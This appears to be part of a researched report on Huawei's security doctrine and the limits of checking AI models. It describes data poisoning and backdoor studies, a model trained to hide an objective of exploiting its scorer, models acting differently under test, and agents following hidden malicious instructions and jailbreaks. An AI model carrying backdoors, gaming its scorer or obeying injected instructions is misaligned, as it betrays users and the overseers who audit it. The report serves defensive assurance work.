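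Shared responsibility matters most when the danger comes from how someone uses a system that works as intended. At the same hearing, Norman Lamb asked Suffolk about Huawei technology in Xinjiang, where an Australian research institute had linked it to a security bureau accused of human rights abuses. Suffolk said that Huawei's contracts there were with third parties. He condemned human rights abuses in general, but said that moral judgements were for lawmakers. The white paper, three months later, includes "no misuse" among its objectives and gives deployers the main responsibility for it. A solution provider could cite that division to answer as Suffolk did, although the office did not mention Xinjiang or surveillance by governments.

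### After 2019

Huawei's later statements on AI keep parts of the rule's substance, but its wording becomes hard to find. The list of security papers on Huawei's website includes an AI paper from 2018 and *Security for AI Systems* from September 2024, but omits the 2019 paper that linked the rule to AI. This may reflect poor upkeep of the list rather than a change of policy. The site's *AI-Self Security* page describes defences against attacks on AI without mentioning the rule or outside testing, but its text comes from the 2018 paper, so it is little evidence of what Huawei thought later.

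The rule survives most clearly in a September 2025 technical white paper on computing infrastructure (Huawei, 2025). Sean Yang, by then the GSPO, does not use Suffolk's three clauses in his preface, but the paper addresses the problem behind "believe no one". A company that runs an AI model in somebody else's data centre has to send its data there in readable form, and has no reliable technical way to confirm that the operator keeps its privacy promises. Huawei calls this a "lack of verifiable commitments".

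Part of their answer is remote attestation, which generally relies on a secret key inside the chip. The machine computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the chip signs the fingerprint with the key. The customer compares this fingerprint with the expected one before sending any data. If the operator has swapped the software, the fingerprints differ and the customer can refuse to proceed.

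This is a real check that a customer can make without the operator's permission. It has the same limit as the binary matching in Banbury, because a customer can confirm that the expected model is running without learning anything about how it behaves. The customer must also trust the chip's maker, in this case Huawei.

Other parts of the 2019 paper have lasted too. Huawei Cloud's *Shared Responsibilities*, a page in the documentation for its AI development platform ModelArts, still refers to a shared responsibility model. In Computer Weekly's *Securing the AI era*, a Huawei representative said that everything the company releases must meet its security baseline and that development includes "multiple layers of testing". This claim covers all Huawei products, as Suffolk's would have, and gives no detail on AI models.

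Huawei has taken part in joint work on standards, which Suffolk had long wanted. A Chinese framework that matches specific AI risks with technical countermeasures names the company in its acknowledgements, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Huawei also co-published a paper on the security of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). It is unclear from these credits what Huawei contributed or whether it argued for independent testing.

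ITWeb reported in 2026 that Lunga Zonke, chief technology officer of Huawei Cloud in sub-Saharan Africa, thought security had not kept pace with companies' use of AI. Huawei's security officer in Thailand said that AI amplifies weaknesses an organisation already has, according to Briefglance's *Huawei Thailand Cybersecurity Chief Warns AI Exposes Governance Gaps*. He also said that Huawei follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such a standard deals mostly with procedures, whereas Suffolk had wanted standards to measure outcomes.

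The statement hardest to reconcile with the rule came from Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026), Xu said that Chinese developers might be unable to see the dangers that American companies reported because their own models were less advanced. He suggested that they might need to speed up until they could feel those risks, while balancing development against safety. Some dangers may appear only in stronger models, but a developer who assumes nothing would want the tests ready before building one, and could start with the failures that the American companies had already described.

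Huawei expects up to 900 billion active agents by 2035. Since agents act on their own, most would probably belong on the highest level of the 2019 scale, the same level as the base station. According to Reuters, China is drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which could give Huawei's testers the common benchmark Suffolk had asked for.

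## How far an AI model can be checked

Huawei's *AI Security White Paper* explained why AI models are hard to check in 2018, a year before Suffolk's office applied the ABC rule to AI. It described four kinds of attack on AI models and the defences available at the time.

In an evasion attack, someone changes the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misreads it. Researchers have modified a "No Entry" sign so that a recognition system took it for a speed limit. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data. In the 2019 paper's drug-dose example, researchers who made 8% of the training data malicious could change the recommended dose by 75% for half of the patients. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives an input that only the attacker knows. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model many questions and uses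 the answers to build a copy. The attacker thereby steals the maker's work and can practise evasion on the copy.

Huawei proposed three layers of defence. "Attack mitigation" means defending against known attacks, for example by filtering the training data. "Model security" means making the model more robust and easier to test, verify and explain. "Architecture security" means designing the surrounding system so that a wrong answer does limited damage.

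### Why a model is harder to check than a program

"Check everything" is hard to apply at the layer of model security. Engineers wrote the software in Huawei's base stations line by line, so the inspectors in Banbury could search it for unsafe functions. A neural network's behaviour is instead determined by its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and a large model has billions of them. An inspector can read every weight and still not know what the model will do with a given input. Huawei concluded that backdoors are harder to find in models than in traditional programs, because a model has no source code.

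Another approach is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network has some property. An inspector might want to prove, for example, that no small change to a particular picture will alter the model's answer. Huawei's paper describes this problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast for every large network. Many networks use artificial neurons that are either active or inactive for a given input, and fifty of these have up to 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. A good solver can rule out many combinations at once, but language models have far more than fifty neurons. Even a finished proof covers only the property the inspector specified.

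The remaining way to check a model is to test it. Huawei's paper warns that the testing tools available at the time relied on public data sets with too few samples to cover many situations that would arise in use.

Huawei therefore relied on four mechanisms in the system around the model. Isolation keeps the model separate from the module that makes the decision, so the model's output is only a suggestion. Detection means watching for attacks and handing control to a person when the risk is high. The other two are a failsafe for when the model is unsure and redundancy through several models, both of which Suffolk's office reused in 2019.

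In effect, Huawei extended "believe no one" to the model. The rule works reasonably well for a model that recommends drug doses, because the surrounding software can reject any dose outside a safe range. It is much harder to apply to an agent that edits files and runs commands, because a harmful command may look like ordinary work.

### Training data

A buyer checking a model from the beginning would start with its training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that data to corrupt the model. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it.

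Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

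This makes checking by sample almost hopeless. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 260 million documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. An inspector who read a million of them at random would find, on average, about one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would have a 38% chance of finding none. The inspector would also have to recognise a poisoned document, which is easy with gibberish but harder with plausible prose.

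The backdoor in the experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of the early training data, gave the models clean post-training, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. With the other kind of trigger, the largest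 model did so on only 10.5%. Because 0.1% of the early training data is far more than 250 documents, the two studies together don't show that 250 documents could plant a lasting backdoor of this kind.

Developers filter the text they collect from the web, but planted text can still get through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated outsiders planting text on other people's web pages. Filters removed most of it, but the researchers estimated that it could still appear in about 0.13% of training documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large data set. When they planted a preference for one company over another, larger models lost more of that preference in post-training. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, so the effect of size may depend on what the attacker plants.

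### Records of where the data came from

Even if nobody can read all the data, a buyer can ask for its provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it. Powell and Oswald (2024) report in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* that data provenance had been called the "biggest issue" with AI from outside suppliers. Suppliers gave concerns about copyright as one reason for not being fully open.

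European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades these summaries in its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has found 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that it thinks should have one. Small open projects such as the Swiss model Apertus get the best marks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gets a D+ for both.

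The summaries leave out basic information. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None named the websites it had collected from, although the template asks for them, so a buyer couldn't look up the pages. In August AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, and named Huawei among the other Chinese companies that had recently released models. AIAL has since added summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance to its list. The list still has none from Huawei, but AIAL doesn't list any Huawei model as needing one.

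Disclosure may have worsened between 2024 and 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40, with training data among the most opaque subjects. The index added new criteria and companies in 2025, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

### Model files

It is much easier to check that nobody has altered a model after its developer finished it. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. The user computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the signed list. If even one weight has changed, the fingerprints will not match.

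Until recently, users of public model-sharing sites had no way to trace a model back to its creator, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), which announced a common signing tool. The chip maker NVIDIA now signs all the models in its NGC catalogue. Its *Model Signature Verification* recommends checking these signatures to organisations whose policy is "trust, but verify", a less strict rule than Suffolk's. However, the check must still be enforced manually when a server downloads a model, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

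A valid signature also does not show what happened to a model before the developer signed it, so a model poisoned before then can still have one. Google (2025), which helped to build the tool, stated that its guarantee assumes "the training infrastructure is trustworthy".

Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed, because someone, often a third party, has compressed the model to fit on an ordinary computer. Compression stores each weight less precisely. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get the identical file. The third party can sign the compressed file, but a dishonest one could just as easily sign a file with a backdoor.

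This is the problem HCSEC had with Huawei's binaries, and it has a similar solution. For four collections that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the publishers had left out. They could then reproduce seven of eight files exactly on a standard type of processor. Publishers could make this check possible with fairly little effort by recording the settings.

Component lists would help a buyer see what else is in the product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), whose members include Britain's NCSC, published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of such a list for AI. These contents include the model's producer, its fingerprint, the earlier models it derives from and its data sets.

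In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate component lists for 97,940 models and scored how complete the lists were. The average was 54 out of 100, and no list scored above 69. Nearly all the lists included basic identification, but only 39% named any data sets. The tool gives credit for a filled-in field whether or not the entry is true, so anyone relying on a list that scored 100 would still have to trust the developer.

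### Behaviour under test

A buyer who cannot verify the data can still test the finished model. Tests allow a fair comparison between vendors and are good at finding common failures, but they are much worse at ruling out rare ones.

Suppose a tester tries 3,000 typical requests and sees no harmful answer. A standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. If the model handles a million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 1,000 failures daily. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but an attacker who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that the tester is unlikely to try.

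Hu and colleagues found that, before post-training, their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. On ordinary requests the poisoned models almost never issued the attacker's command. A buyer who ran only these tests would have had no reason to suspect that the model was poisoned. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

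### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity means. If they succeed, an inspector might find a hidden function without guessing its trigger.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and combined interpretability with searches of the data and probing of the model's behaviour. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would.

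The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the hidden objective themselves, and the teams knew they were looking for something. A search that finds no hidden objective does not prove that there is none, because the method may not have been good enough. The clearest lesson of the experiment is that customers who can only put questions to a model are badly placed to check it, however skilled they are.

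### Who does the checking

In 2014, Suffolk asked whether a testing laboratory is independent of the vendor, what it may see, and who can change its report before others read it. These questions apply just as well to AI. The US government's tests of DeepSeek's models do fairly well on all three.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with several American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that a third party had hidden in their task. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

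CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, and because DeepSeek publishes its weights, CAISI did not need the company's permission to test the models or publish the results. It also tested American models the same way, which made its evaluation fairer than HCSEC's reports on Huawei alone. But CAISI's parent department promotes American technology, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American superiority. That is a reason to have someone else repeat the tests, but not to dismiss them. The tests measured how easily others could misuse the models, not whether anyone had planted a backdoor. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the figures are no longer a guide to its current products.

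Outsiders have much less access when a developer keeps its weights private, because the developer then decides what they may see. The developer can hire an auditor. HCSEC's record suggests that an auditor can still be independent when the company pays it, but British officials also supervised HCSEC. The value of an audit depends on whether the auditor can see the weights and training data and can publish findings the company dislikes.

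### What the standards certify

Suffolk complained in 2013 that security standards were not standard, and AI standards now vary in a similar way. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Huawei's security officer in Thailand cited, cover an organisation's policies, risk assessments and reviews, so a company can hold a valid certificate and still release a model with a backdoor. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates.

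The technical standards are narrower and easier to verify. The common signing format lets a buyer confirm who signed a file and that it has not changed since. The G7's list sets out what a vendor should disclose about the components, but neither standard certifies that the model behaves well.

Powell and Oswald define assurance much more strictly, as showing how far an AI system does everything its supplier says it will do, "and nothing it shouldn't do". Testing can provide good evidence of the first part, but nobody can fully establish the second for current models. Powell and Oswald recommend that the supplier and the buyer compile the evidence together for each intended use, and that contracts oblige the supplier to disclose the information the buyer needs. They also want government departments to train people to review the evidence, because a buyer who can't judge it must rely on the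 supplier's word.
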